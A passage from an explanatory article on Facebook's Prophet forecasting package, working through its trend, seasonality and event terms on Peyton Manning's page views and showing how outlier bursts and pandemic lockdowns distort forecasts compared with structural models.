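If the rate halves to 0.05 on day 70, the correction is 20 × (1 − 2) = −20, and m moves from 50 to 30. The new exponent is −0.05 × (70 − 30) = −2, the same as the old −0.1 × (70 − 50), so the curve's value on day 70 is still 881. Later changepoints use the same formula with the current values of m and the rate.

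Facebook's *Forecasting Growth* explains that the user must supply the capacity for every date, past and future, and that it can rise over time. Prophet does not estimate it, so a long-range logistic forecast depends heavily on the user's estimate of the market's size. The user can also set a lower limit, which defaults to zero.

### Weekly and yearly waves

Prophet builds each seasonal pattern from Fourier terms, which are pairs of cosine and sine waves:

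s(t) = Σ [aₙ cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ sin(2πnt/P)], for n = 1 to N

P is the length of the cycle in days, and N, the order, is the number of pairs. The default order is 10 for the yearly pattern, with P = 365.25, and 3 for the weekly pattern, with P = 7. This gives 20 yearly coefficients and 6 weekly ones.

Six coefficients are enough to give every weekday its own effect, since the seven effects must add up to zero. The yearly pattern is more restricted because its fastest wave has a 36.5-day cycle, or about 18 days from peak to trough. That is fast enough for the rise and fall of interest over a football season, but too slow for a spike of a day or two. A higher order allows sharper changes, but each step up adds two coefficients and increases the risk of fitting noise.

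Prophet models seasonality with the same kind of waves as the trigonometric form of a structural model, but without the random disturbances. The coefficients are constant, so the fitted pattern is identical every year. By default, Prophet includes a yearly pattern only if the history covers at least two years, and a weekly one only if it covers at least two weeks.

A fixed weekly pattern fits Manning's page badly because traffic rises on Sundays and Mondays only when there are games. The documentation copied by Nextjournal uses two weekly patterns instead, one for September to January and one for the rest of the year, so the large Sunday and Monday increases appear only in the football season. The user has to define the two periods because Prophet does not detect them.

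### Play-off games as listed events

A play-off game attracts more readers than an ordinary Sunday game. To include such games, the user gives Prophet a list of event names and dates, both past and future. The event component is

h(t) = Σ κᵢ × Zᵢ(t)

where Zᵢ(t) is the indicator for event i and κᵢ is its effect. All events with the same name share the same effect. The user can also extend an event to the days around it, and each of these days has its own coefficient. A window from 0 to +1, for instance, covers the day of the game and the day after.

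Facebook's *Modeling Holidays* lists 14 play-off games in which Manning played. Three of them were Super Bowls, the final game of the season, and these also appear under a second name, so that their extra effect adds to the ordinary play-off effect. The estimates are:

| Effect on log views | Day of the game | Day after |
|---|---|---|
| Play-off game | 1.220 | 1.900 |
| Extra for a Super Bowl | 1.205 | 1.445 |
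| Super Bowl in total | 2.425 | 3.345 |

When the effects are converted from logarithms, an ordinary play-off game multiplies views by 3.4 on the day and by 6.7 the day after. A Super Bowl multiplies them by 11 on the day and by 28 the day after. These effects come on top of the usual weekly and yearly patterns.

Prophet estimates the extra effect of a Super Bowl from only two games, in 2010 and 2014, because the third took place after the data end. Event effects have a normal prior centred on zero, and its default standard deviation of 10 hardly restrains them, since the largest value in the rescaled series is 1. A tighter prior mainly reduces effects estimated from little data. In Nextjournal's copy, reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 lowers the extra Super Bowl effect on the day after the game by a third, but lowers the play-off effect by only 3%, because the data include twelve play-off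 games.

If an event does not recur, the user lists only its past date. The model estimates the event's past effect and leaves it out of the forecast. With only one occurrence, the estimate is the difference between that day's value and the rest of the curve, like the museum's 42 extra visitors.

### Later news about Manning

The data end on 20 January 2016, three days after Manning's team won a play-off game. The documentation's list includes two later games, on 24 January and 7 February. Both games were already scheduled, but Manning would play in the second, the Super Bowl, only if his team won the first.

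Listing both games therefore gives the model information that nobody had at the forecast origin. This is harmless in a software demonstration, but it would invalidate a test of accuracy. A forecaster working on 20 January would have needed two forecasts, one for a win and one for a defeat. For the day after the Super Bowl, the forecast for a win is 28 times as high with the event effect as without it.

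Manning retired after that Super Bowl, and the history has no data on how interest in his page changes when he stops playing. The quick-start forecast, which has no listed events, repeats the usual Monday peak even though he no longer had any games. It gives about 5,000 views for Monday 16 January 2017 and 3,400 for the following Wednesday.

In the launch post, Taylor and Letham attribute a fall in the fitted trend to Manning's recent retirement. The published data end before he retired, so this explanation can't be right unless the post used a longer series. As with the British driver series, it is easy to find a plausible explanation for a trend change afterwards.

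### Fitting a single best estimate

To fit the model, the software searches for the parameter values that minimise a total made up of the errors and the penalties:

Σ(y − ŷ)²/(2σ²) + n log σ + Σ|δⱼ|/τ + Σβᵢ²/(2σᵢ²)

ŷ is the fitted curve, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of observations. The βᵢ are the seasonal and event coefficients, and each σᵢ is the standard deviation of the prior on βᵢ. Weak priors on the starting slope, the starting height and the noise add a little to the total.

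With the default settings, the penalty is 0.1/0.05 = 2 for a slope change of 0.1, but only 0.1²/(2 × 10²) = 0.00005 for a seasonal coefficient of 0.1. The priors therefore restrain the trend but leave the seasonal pattern and event effects almost free to fit the data. Extreme days strongly influence this fit because their errors are squared, and Facebook recommends removing them before fitting.

Prophet can estimate its parameters in two ways, as Sean Taylor explained in *Facebook's Prophet uses Stan* (2017), on Andrew Gelman's blog. It can find the single most probable set of parameters, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate, or use full sampling, which draws many sets, with the more probable ones appearing more often. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each parameter is. Stan is a programming language for statistical models, and using it allowed the Python and R versions of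 Prophet to share the same core.

Prophet computes a single estimate of each parameter by default, mainly because it is fast. In Facebook's documentation, fitting the whole Manning series this way takes 1.3 seconds, whereas full sampling takes minutes. But a single estimate leaves out the uncertainty in a Super Bowl effect based on only two games.

### Intervals from simulated slope changes

The central forecast extends the last slope unchanged. For the prediction interval, the software assumes that the slope will keep changing as often, and by as much on average, as it did in the past. It calculates the average absolute slope change over all the changepoints:

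λ = (1/S) × Σ|δⱼ|

where S is the number of changepoints. It then simulates many possible futures. If the history has T observations, each future period has a probability of S/T of being a changepoint, with a slope change drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale λ. For Manning, with 25 changepoints in 2,905 observations, a forecast of one year contains about three simulated changes. The software adds random noise to each simulated path and reads the interval off the results. The default settings, listed in the package manual, *Package 'prophet'* by Taylor and Letham, are 1,000 simulated paths and an 80% interval.

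For Monday 16 January 2017, the interval runs from about 2,400 to 10,700 views around the central forecast of 5,000. Although wide, it accounts by default only for future slope changes and noise. Including uncertainty in the seasonal pattern requires full sampling. The documentation copied by Nextjournal warns users not to expect accurate coverage, because future trend changes probably won't resemble past ones.

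Averaging over all the candidate changepoints also causes a problem when a history contains one large break. Suppose the slope changed by 0.5 at one candidate and stayed the same at the other 24. Then λ, the average size of a change, is 0.5/25 = 0.02, and the simulated futures contain many small changes instead of an occasional large one. The probability that a simulated change is at least as large as the real one is exp(−0.5/0.02), or about one in 70 billion, so the simulation practically rules out another such break.

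A more flexible trend also produces wider intervals, because larger fitted slope changes in the history lead to larger simulated ones. Taylor and Letham suggest treating very wide intervals as a warning that the trend may have been fitted to noise.

### No running estimate of the present

Prophet fits one curve to the whole history, whereas a structural model keeps a running estimate of the current level. An error yesterday therefore affects Prophet's forecast for tomorrow only by slightly changing the curve. Taylor and Letham call this a "curve-fitting exercise", in contrast to models that explicitly describe how each value depends on earlier ones.

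The difference is large when a series has just shifted. Suppose Manning's page runs above the fitted curve by the same amount on each of the last ten days. The last straight segment of Prophet's trend covers 581 observations, so those ten days have little weight, and by a rough calculation, refitting would raise the end of the trend by at most 7% of the gap. A structural model with the seat-belt model's gain of 0.23 would close 93% of the gap in ten observations. Prophet's slow response helps if the extra views soon disappear, but it is a serious weakness if they last.

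New data also require a new fit. Each model object can be fitted only once, but a new object can start its search from the old parameters, which cuts the fitting time for the Manning series to about 0.2 seconds. The candidate changepoints move too, because their positions depend on the length of the history.

In return, Prophet accepts unevenly spaced observations and missing days, and anyone familiar with regression can add a variable. Structural models also handle missing values, so that advantage is mainly over ARIMA. *NeuralProphet*, Meta AI's later announcement of a successor package, says the new model can use recent observations directly, which Prophet doesn't do. Its example is a sudden rise in server load, which may continue and should therefore affect the next forecasts.

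### The 2017 accuracy test

Taylor and Letham tested Prophet on one series, the number of events that users created on Facebook each day. The series has weekly and yearly patterns, a sharp dip around Christmas and New Year, and a change in trend near the end. They used a rolling origin, forecasting from nine dates, one per quarter after the first year, and compared the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) at horizons of up to 180 days.

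There were four rivals, all of them automatic:

- an ARIMA model chosen by software
- an exponential smoothing model chosen by software
- a seasonal naive forecast that repeats the previous week
- TBATS, a relative of exponential smoothing that can handle several seasonal patterns at once

With its default settings, Prophet had the lowest error at every horizon. According to the paper, much of the other methods' error came from the yearly pattern. After the Christmas dip, these methods extended the low values into the new year. The ARIMA forecasts also missed the weekly pattern and made large errors when the trend changed near the forecast date.

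This is weak evidence of general accuracy. The developers chose the series, and it has the features they designed Prophet to handle. Of the four other methods, only TBATS modeled a yearly pattern. Repeating the values from a year earlier would have been a simple baseline, and harder to beat on the Christmas dip. The nine forecasts also overlap, because they start three months apart and each covers six months, so they amount to fewer than nine independent tests. Later studies used far more series.

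The paper's illustrations also show errors in Prophet's forecasts. One forecast used only a year of data and fitted the yearly pattern too closely. Prophet now omits that pattern by default when there is less than two years of history. Another forecast, made shortly after the trend changed, continued in the old direction. With three more months of data, the forecast reflected the change.

### What the analyst has to do

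Taylor and Letham intended Prophet to be used with an analyst's oversight. At Facebook, many people needed forecasts and knew their products well, but few had training in time series. The paper therefore proposes a loop in which software makes and tests the forecasts and flags the doubtful ones, and an analyst then corrects the model.

An analyst can adjust the model without knowing the mathematics. Someone who knows the size of a market can set the capacity, and someone who knows when a product was launched can enter that date as a changepoint. An analyst can also list holidays, or adjust the priors if the fitted trend looks too stiff or too erratic.

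The software repeats forecasts from past dates and uses the errors to decide which forecasts need attention. If Prophet does much worse than simple baselines, its model of the trend or seasonality probably needs changing. If every method misses on the same date, that date may be an outlier. A sharp rise in error from one forecast date to the next suggests that the series has changed. Taylor and Letham say that adding changepoints and removing outliers fixed most of the problems they encountered.

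Most of these corrections depend on knowledge from outside the data, and the model can use only some kinds of that knowledge. After Manning's retirement, for example, an analyst could apply the off-season weekly pattern to all future dates and stop listing play-off games. But the yearly pattern would still rise every autumn, and the analyst couldn't estimate from the data how far interest falls when a player retires.

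If a scheduled event has never happened before, its estimated effect stays at zero, the centre of its prior. Entering the date of the museum's first free day would therefore leave the forecast unchanged, and the analyst would have to add the expected extra visitors by hand.

The launch post says that Prophet's default forecasts are often as accurate as those of skilled forecasters, but gives no figures. The paper makes a more cautious claim about human corrections, citing only anecdotal evidence that they help. Both the default model and analysts' adjustments therefore still needed further testing when the package was released.

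### Prophet in 2026

Prophet still receives new releases. PyPI's *Prophet*, the page for the Python version, lists version 1.5.0, dated 5 October 2026. The R version is behind, at 1.1.7, according to *prophet*, Taylor and Letham's page in the R package archive.

Facebook's documentation says there are "no plans to further develop the underlying Prophet model", citing a 2023 blog post on the state of the project. It directs users who want the best available accuracy to other forecasting libraries.

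## How a burst of page views distorts the forecast

Prophet's documentation includes two series with bad values deliberately added. Both contain the logarithm of daily views of the Wikipedia page for R, the statistical language. The bad values fill all of 2010 in the first series and are a group of extremes in June 2015 in the second. Facebook fits the default model to each series and forecasts three years ahead.

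The first forecast has a reasonable trend but far too wide a prediction interval. In the second, the central forecast is wrong. The model has included the June values in its yearly pattern, so "their effect reverberates into the future forever". The two disturbances affect the forecasts differently because one lasts longer than the other.

### Why extreme values pull so hard

Prophet's fit penalizes squared errors because Taylor and Letham give the noise a normal distribution. A point one standard deviation from the curve adds 0.5 to the penalty, and a point ten standard deviations away adds 50. A point's pull on the curve is proportional to its distance, so one point ten standard deviations away pulls as hard as ten points one standard deviation away.

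A disturbance distorts only the model components that can fit its shape, so a year-long block, a month-long burst and a one-day spike affect different components.

### A bad year becomes a set of trend changes

The yearly pattern repeats, so it can't account for unusually low page views in 2010 without lowering every other year too. The weekly pattern has the same problem. If nobody has listed an event, only the trend and the noise can account for the drop.

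Suppose the natural logarithm of page views in an eight-year series falls by 1 (a 63% drop) for one year and then recovers. The 25 candidate changepoints lie 0.256 years apart. To fall by 1 between two adjacent changepoints, the trend needs a slope of −1/0.256, or −3.9 a year. It then has to level off, climb back equally fast and level off again. The full path takes four slope changes of 3.9 each.

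The prior does little to prevent this. If the largest logged value is 10, each change is 3.9 × 8/10 = 3.1 in Prophet's rescaled units, and its penalty is 3.1/0.05 = 62. The four penalties add up to about 250. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, leaving the year unexplained would add a penalty of 365 × 1²/(2 × 0.3²), or about 2,000.

The four changes cancel out, so the slope is the same after the bad year as before it, and the central forecast is not distorted. But Prophet bases its intervals on the average absolute slope change, which is now at least 4 × 3.9/25 = 0.62 a year. Its simulated futures contain about three slope changes a year, averaging that size. By a rough calculation, the simulated trend has a standard deviation of 0.9 after one year, which corresponds to a factor of 2.5 in views. After three years, the standard deviation is 4.7, which corresponds to a factor of about 100.

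Packt's *Correcting outliers that cause wide uncertainty intervals*, part of a textbook on Prophet, gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a bug at Instagram capped the recorded likes on National Geographic's posts at 100,000 for a year. Again the central forecast hardly moves, but the intervals become much wider.

### A bad month returns every year

A trend whose changepoints are three months apart can't follow a month-long burst, but the yearly waves can rise and fall within a few weeks. We can calculate how much of the burst these waves absorb by fitting them with ordinary least squares, ignoring the priors and the trend.

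Take three years of daily data, T = 1,095 days, and the default order of 10. Over whole years, the 20 waves are practically uncorrelated, and the squares of each one add up to T/2. The coefficient of each wave is therefore 2/T times the sum of the data multiplied by that wave. For a series that is zero except for a spike of height A on day t₀, this gives

aₙ = (2A/T) × cos(2πnt₀/P)

bₙ = (2A/T) × sin(2πnt₀/P)

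Putting these into the formula for the seasonal pattern, and using the rule that cos x cos y + sin x sin y = cos(x − y), we get

s(t) = (2A/T) × Σ cos(2πn(t − t₀)/P), for n = 1 to 10

All ten cosines equal 1 on the date of the spike and on the same date each year, so the pattern there equals 20A/T. In a series of 1,095 days, a spike of 1,000 views adds 20 × 1,000/1,095, or about 18 views, on that date every year.

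The echo is wider than the spike. It adds 16 views to the forecast five days from the anniversary, 9 at ten days and 2 at fifteen. At 25 days it subtracts 5 views, because waves that add up to a peak must also dip around it.

A 30-day burst of 1,000 extra views a day acts as 30 one-day spikes whose effects on the yearly pattern overlap. On the anniversary of the middle of the burst, the middle days each add 18 views to the pattern, and the first and last days each add only 3. The average is 12, so the pattern is 30 × 12 = 360 views too high on that date. About a month before and after, it is roughly 50 views too low.

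Simple averaging gives nearly the same answer. One June was 1,000 above normal and the other two were normal, so the average June is 333 above normal. The waves reproduce this month-long hump with a slight overshoot, but they keep less than 2% of the height of a one-day spike.

A one-day spike also distorts the weekly pattern. If it falls on a Thursday, the six weekly coefficients add 6 × 1,000/1,095, or 5.5 views, to every Thursday in the forecast. A 30-day burst covers every day of the week almost equally, so it hardly affects this pattern.

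Anything the seasonal patterns don't absorb counts as noise. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 100, the 30-day burst raises the model's estimate to about 170. The 80% interval then widens from ±128 views to about ±220 on every day of the forecast, including days far from June.

Facebook (2017) claimed at release that Prophet's regression approach handles outliers "more gracefully" than traditional time-series models. These calculations support that claim for isolated spikes in a long history, but not for bursts.

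### A burst just before the forecast

A burst that is still running when the forecast starts tilts the whole last segment of the trend. By default, Prophet places no changepoints in the last fifth of the history, so it can't fit the burst with its own short trend segment.

Suppose the last 30 days of the three-year series run 1,000 above normal. The final segment covers 219 days. We hold the line fixed at the last changepoint and again ignore the priors and the yearly pattern. If x is the number of days since that changepoint, the burst adds a slope of

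Σ(x × excess) / Σx² = 6,135,000 / 3,525,170 = 1.74 views a day

At the forecast origin, the line is 219 × 1.74 = 381 views too high. If the burst ends the next day, the error still grows to about 540 views after 90 days. In a full fit, the yearly pattern absorbs part of the burst, which reduces the trend error but adds some of the excess to the forecast a year later.

Extending the range of candidate changepoints to the first 90% of the history makes this forecast worse. The last segment shrinks to 110 days, the added slope rises to 6.4 views a day, and the error after 90 days is about 1,270 views, which is larger than the burst.

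### The same shock in a structural model

A burst of page views shifts a structural model's forecast immediately, and the effect then fades. One example is a local level model whose gain has settled at 0.27. This value is realistic, since it matches the gain implied by an example on the yearly flow of the Nile from Estima, the maker of a statistics package, which uses variances of 15,099 for the noise and 1,469.1 for the level.

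Let a spike of 100 arrive in an otherwise ordinary series. The filter moves the level up by 27. Because the local level forecast is flat, every future day in the forecast rises by 27, whether it is tomorrow or a year away. The next ordinary observation is 27 below the forecast, so the filter takes back 27% of the excess, or 7.3. The excess in the level then runs

27.0, 19.7, 14.4, 10.5, 7.7, 5.6, …

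and falls below 1 after eleven ordinary observations. The excesses in the successive one-step forecasts add up to 27/0.27 = 100, so the model makes the spike's full height in later errors, spread over many days.

A forecaster who updates daily recovers within two weeks, but a yearly plan made the day after the spike keeps the error of 27 for the whole year. *Forecasting: theory and practice* (*Forecasting*, 2020) makes the same point about ARIMA, where outliers nearest the forecast origin do the most harm because the observations there get the largest weights.

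A 30-day burst of 1,000 extra page views a day raises a structural model's estimated level by almost 1,000. After seven ordinary days, about 110 of that increase remains. If the burst falls in June in the middle of the history, Prophet would add 360 views a day to its fit every June. A structural model with a yearly pattern can also absorb some of the burst into that pattern, but a small seasonal variance limits how much.

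The spike also raises the estimated noise variance, because maximum likelihood estimation treats a jump that reverses immediately as noise. In a series of 200 observations with a noise variance of 100, one spike of 100 adds roughly 100²/200 = 50 to that variance. The gain then falls from 0.27 to about 0.23, and the model responds more slowly to real changes.

### Removing the bad days

In both examples, Facebook's remedy is to set the bad values to missing but keep their dates, and Prophet fills in its own predictions. In the worked example, this removes the echo completely.

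Packt recommends deletion only if other cycles contain values for the missing part of the season. Deleting one of three Junes is harmless, but if the history contains only one, no data constrain the yearly seasonal curve during that month.

In a structural model, the filter skips the correction step on deleted days, so the variance of its level estimate, P, grows. With a noise variance of 100 and a variance of 10 for daily level changes, P rises from 37 to 337 over a 30-day gap. The gain for the next observation is then 337/437 = 0.77. A gain this high helps if the burst has ended, but if the analyst stopped deleting a day too soon, the filter adds 77% of that day's excess to the level.

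Removing bad data also requires deciding which points are bad. Adobe's *Statistical techniques* describes a forecasting service, built on Prophet, that can remove points more than six standard deviations out. The option is off by default, on the assumption that all the data are valid. Such a rule can miss long bursts, which distort the forecast more than one-day spikes do. If we calculate the standard deviation from the whole three-year series, with noise of 100 and no trend or seasonality, a one-day spike of 1,000 raises it only to 105. The spike is more than nine standard deviations out, so the rule removes it. A 30-day burst of the same height raises the standard deviation to 191, which puts the burst days only about five standard deviations out, and the rule keeps nearly all of them.

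*Forecasting* describes a more careful search by Marczak and Proietti (2016), who test indicators for spikes and level shifts across the series in a structural model.

### Marking them as a one-off event

Packt's *Modeling outliers as special events* suggests listing the outlier days as a one-time holiday. The event term then accounts for the excess, and the trend and seasonal terms fit the rest.

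How well an event term works depends on how many coefficients it has. If each day of the event has its own coefficient, the term can match each value almost exactly, which is nearly the same as deleting those days. If all the days share one coefficient, they still provide information about the season. This is useful for a year-long block, because one coefficient can account for the lower level while the 365 days of data still inform the weekly and yearly patterns.

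A shared coefficient gives every day of the burst the same effect. Suppose a burst starts at 2,000 extra views a day and fades steadily to zero over 30 days. The coefficient removes the average, 1,000 views, from each day. The first half of the month is then still about 500 views too high on average and the second half about 500 too low, and the yearly waves will fit part of that difference. The analyst also has to choose the burst's first and last dates, which is hard while it is still fading.

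### Taking logarithms

Fitting the model to the logarithm of page views reduces the distortion, because a logarithm compresses large values. If the page normally gets 500 views a day, a burst of 1,000 extra triples the count, which adds 1.10 to its logarithm. The yearly pattern retains 36% of this, or 0.39, so the June forecast is 48% too high. The excess is about 240 views a day, compared with 360 without logarithms. The benefit grows with the size of the burst. For 10,000 extra views a day, the excess falls from about 3,600 to about 1,000.

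Neither echo is small, and both of Facebook's damaged series were already in logarithms.

Taking logarithms makes low values distort the forecast more. If a faulty counter records 5 views a day instead of 500 for a month, the logarithm drops by 4.6, far more than it rises in either burst. The forecast for the next June falls to about 95 views a day, compared with about 320 without logarithms.

### Errors with heavier tails

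Another remedy changes the noise distribution. Harvey and Luati (2014), in *Filtering With Heavy Tails*, replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which allows extreme values to occur more often. Simply allowing larger shocks in an ARIMA model would not solve the problem, they point out, because a large observation would still enter the level and take time to work its way out. They therefore change the update itself. The level moves by κu instead of Kv, where

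u = v / (1 + v²/(νs²))

Here v is the forecast error, s is the scale of the distribution, κ acts as the gain, and ν is the number of degrees of freedom, with lower values giving heavier tails. With s = 10 and ν = 3, an error of 10 gives u = 7.5, but an error of 100 gives only u = 2.9. With κ = 0.27, the error of 100 therefore raises the forecast by 0.8 instead of 27.

The method does little harm when there are no outliers. In 5,000 simulations with normal data, Harvey and Luati never estimated ν below 200, and at such values the t-distribution is almost normal. Computation is also less of an obstacle than it was. Many earlier robust filters needed repeated optimisation or large numbers of random samples at each step, while *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) presents a filter with direct update formulas.

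The robust filter's main drawback is that it also ignores lasting changes at first, because a lasting jump of 100 is identical to a spike on its first day. The table compares this filter with three alternatives, with their settings held fixed.

| Method | Rise in forecast after a spike of 100 | Observations needed to absorb half of a lasting jump of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, gain 0.27 | 27 | 3 |
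| Ordinary filter, gain 0.05 | 5 | 14 |
| Errors capped at two standard deviations | 6 | 8 |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | 0.8 | about 50 |

The second row uses a lower gain. *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026) illustrates the same trade-off for exponential smoothing with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, where the high weights follow the outliers and the low ones lag behind the series. The third row is based on a method by Gelper and colleagues, described in *Robust Factorization of Real-world Tensor Streams with Patterns, Missing Values, and Outliers* (2021). Before updating the level, the method replaces any observation more than two standard deviations from its forecast with the value at that limit.

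A burst lasts longer than a spike but not as long as a lasting jump. After 30 days at 100 above normal, the Student's t filter has raised its level by about 27, which is as far as the ordinary filter moves in one day. This small adjustment helps if the burst is about to end, but makes the forecast about 73 too low if the burst lasts another month.

Prophet's standard model has no such option. Meta AI's NeuralProphet uses the Huber loss by default, which squares small errors but counts large ones in proportion to their size, so a point's pull on the curve stops growing once it is far enough away. For the three Junes, minimising squared errors gives their average, 333, minimising absolute errors gives their median, zero, and the Huber loss gives something in between. Robust fitting protects the forecast only when most years have no burst at that time of year. If two of the three Junes had contained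 a burst, the median would have been 1,000.

### Making the components stiffer

The last remedy is to restrict the model instead of changing the data. Facebook's *Trend Changepoints* shows a fit with the trend setting τ reduced from 0.05 to 0.001. In the bad-year example, this multiplies the penalty for the four slope changes by 50, from 250 to 12,500. The penalty now outweighs the better fit gained by following the bad year, so the trend stays almost straight and the intervals no longer become extremely wide.

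Prophet then treats the bad year as noise, which raises the noise standard deviation from 0.3 to about 0.45 and pulls the trend down by roughly 12%. Prophet may also miss a real change in growth, because the same fifty-fold penalty applies to it.

A stiffer trend does nothing about the June echo, because the yearly coefficients have their own, much weaker prior. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in rescaled units. Reducing the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 0.01 multiplies every yearly coefficient by

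(T/2) / (T/2 + 0.1²/0.01²) = 547.5/647.5 = 0.85

The echo falls from 360 to about 305, but the real seasonal pattern also shrinks by 15% because the prior shrinks both alike. Reducing the number of wave pairs from ten to three cuts the echo to about 155. But the fastest remaining wave takes four months to complete a cycle, so the model also loses any real seasonal movement that lasts only a few weeks.

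### The next burst

All these remedies improve the forecast for ordinary days, but none predicts the date of the next burst, and some lower the probability that the forecast assigns to another one.

Deleting the burst from the three-year series returns the noise standard deviation to 100 and the 80% interval to ±128 views. A new burst of 1,000 views would then be ten standard deviations above the forecast, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. Yet burst days made up 30 of the 1,095 days in the original data, or 2.7%. Deleting the burst is therefore the right way to estimate the June pattern, but it makes the model understate the risk of another burst.

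Heavy-tailed noise partly corrects this. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 100, about one day in a thousand falls more than 1,000 views above the centre. But the model draws each day's noise independently, so it allows for isolated spikes and assigns almost no probability to 30 high days in a row.

Modeling the burst as a one-off event at least keeps an estimate of its size. Packt notes that the user can enter the event again at a future date of their choice to simulate a repeat. For the R page, that would show how another burst like the one in June 2015 would affect the number of views.

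## Pandemic lockdowns and lasting changes in demand

An analyst using Prophet to forecast a supermarket's daily sales for 2021 had entered the lockdown as an event, but the model still predicted a spike much like the one in March 2020, when shoppers stocked up in a panic for the first lockdown. Lightrun's *How to make the model ignore covid for 2021 projections?* reproduces the analyst's question from GitHub, which hosts Prophet's code, with an answer that Ben Letham posted on 7 January 2021.

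The analyst had listed all 69 days from 11 March to 18 May as separate occurrences of one event, and Prophet gives every occurrence the same effect. Sales were unusual only in the first days, so the shared effect was small. Prophet therefore attributed the rest of the spike to the yearly pattern and repeated it in 2021.

The analyst's entry helped little, as we can estimate with the method used for the June burst of page views. Suppose that, in a three-year history, sales ran 1,000 a day above normal for the first 14 of the 69 days and were normal afterwards. With no event listed, the yearly seasonal component adds about 233 sales a day to the middle of that fortnight every year. With one shared effect for all 69 days, the estimated effect is 213 sales a day, and the seasonal component still adds about 185.

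Letham solved this by listing a single event on 11 March and extending it over the next 68 days. Each day then has its own effect, so the event term can follow the spike and keep it out of the yearly pattern. Letham added that a shorter window would probably work, since the panic ended quickly. In the example, 14 days would be enough.

Panic buying raised sales only briefly. Other series moved to a new level and stayed there for months or years, which is harder for Prophet to fit.

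### An overnight fall becomes a ramp

A hypothetical city-centre café sells 1,000 coffees a day, with a noise standard deviation of 50. A lockdown cuts sales to 400 overnight, somewhere in the middle of the café's three years of daily data.

Prophet's trend can't jump, so it has to slide from 1,000 coffees a day to 400. With default settings, the candidate changepoints are 876/25 = 35 days apart, and the fastest slide between two of them falls by 17 coffees each day. The prior penalises slope changes, and by a rough calculation, sliding over 70 days lowers the total penalty because it halves those changes. The fitted trend then starts falling about five weeks before the lockdown begins and stops about five weeks after. It is about 300 coffees too low on the last normal day and about 300 too high on the first day of lockdown.

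A trend made of connected lines works much better when behaviour changes gradually. NHSX, a digital unit of England's health service, fitted Prophet to a weekly primary-care series that grew quickly while people were adopting a service and more slowly in 2022. One bend in the trend was enough to describe the slowdown.

The café's two large slope changes widen its prediction intervals, as happened with the bad year of page views. The simulated trend has a standard deviation of about 70 coffees after 90 days and 590 after a year.

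If the fall is recent, the central forecast is also wrong. Suppose the lockdown began 60 days before the forecast origin. The last default changepoint is 219 days before the origin, so one straight line has to cover 159 normal days and 60 lockdown days. Its slope changes by −1.94 coffees a day, by the same calculation as for a burst just before the forecast. The forecast is 576 at the origin, when the café is selling 400. It falls to 400 about three months later and reaches −130 after a year.

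The *Saving models* page of Facebook's Prophet documentation lists three built-in trends: connected lines, the logistic curve and a flat line. A trend with steps requires changing the source code, and the page links to an example. Adding a step indicator like the one for the seat-belt law is easier, but the user must decide how long it stays at 1.

### What a jump does to a structural model

In a structural model the level takes a random step every day, and a fall of 600 in one step is possible but extremely unlikely. If the café's level variance was 25 before the lockdown, a typical daily step was 5 coffees, and the fall was 120 times that size.

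When the software estimates the variances again, one fall of 600 in 1,095 days adds about 600²/1,095 = 329 to the level variance, which rises from 25 to 354. With a noise variance of 2,500, this raises the gain from 0.10 to 0.31. The model would then absorb 93% of another lasting fall within a week, instead of half. It would also react three times as strongly to an ordinary busy day.

The intervals widen, mostly at long horizons:

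| Horizon | 95% interval before the fall | 95% interval after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | ±103 | ±118 |
| 90 days | ±138 | ±367 |

After a year, the standard deviation of the forecast error is about 364 coffees, compared with 590 for Prophet's simulated trend.

Even when the structural model estimates the level on each date using data from before and after it, it spreads the fall over several days. It places 41% of the fall before the lockdown and 41% after its first day, nearly all of it within a week either way. This is still far sharper than Prophet's ten-week decline.

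A step indicator starting on the lockdown's date avoids both problems. The level variance stays at about 25, and the model estimates the new level from the lockdown days alone, with a standard error of about 50/√7 = 19 coffees after a week.

### The same history with two forecasts

Facebook's *Modeling Holidays and Special Events* describes how to treat shocks that will not recur as one-off events, which Prophet leaves out of the forecast. The user can list each lockdown under its own name so that each has its own effect.

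While a lockdown is still running, modelling it as a one-off event is the same regression as modelling it as a lasting step. Suppose the café gives all 60 lockdown days one shared effect. The event and step indicators are then identical on every date in the history, so if they have the same prior, the two models fit equally well and no test on past data can decide between them. But the event indicator switches off at the forecast origin, so that model forecasts 1,000 coffees for the next day, while the step stays on and gives a forecast of 400.

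A forecaster could easily have mistaken the pandemic rise in American video streaming for a permanent change. Fortune (2021) polled adults and found that the share who streamed video every day rose from 29% in October 2019 to 45% in May 2020, then fell back to 29% by March 2021. A forecast with a permanent step added in May 2020 would have been 16 percentage points too high ten months later.

Official statisticians had the same difficulty. Whiting and Zhang, of the Australian Bureau of Statistics, explain that final estimates of the trend and seasonal factors for each date use data from before and after it, so the first estimates depend on assumptions about what will happen next. They warn that COVID-19 could affect the trend, the seasonal component or the irregular remainder.

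Other series can help with this choice. Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, estimate a shock's effect from series that went through similar shocks earlier, with known outcomes. The café, for example, could look at sales in a city that had already reopened. How much this helps depends on how similar the two shocks are.

Listing every lockdown separately improves the fit to past data but gives the model no estimate for the next lockdown. A shared name, or a column equal to 1 on all lockdown days and 0 otherwise, gives an average effect that the user can apply to future dates. The Anvil's *Forecasting Lockdowns*, a newsletter issue from November 2020, uses such a column to forecast visits to a British website during a hypothetical lockdown in early 2021. The forecast returns to normal as soon as the column returns to 0,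 so it assumes that visitors' habits recover immediately.

None of this was possible before the first lockdown. Prophet returns an error if a regressor has the same value throughout the history, because its effect can't be estimated. Rafferty (2023) writes in the *Modeling shocks such as COVID-19 lockdowns* section of his Prophet textbook that, in the middle of the pandemic, the software would have had as much difficulty as the experts in predicting when the pandemic would end.

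### When the week itself changes

Lockdowns also changed weekly patterns of demand. At a workshop of the IAB, the board that oversees the internet's technical architecture, network operators and researchers reported large changes in internet traffic during the pandemic. Traffic from homes rose, mobile traffic fell, and on some networks the difference between working days and weekends changed.

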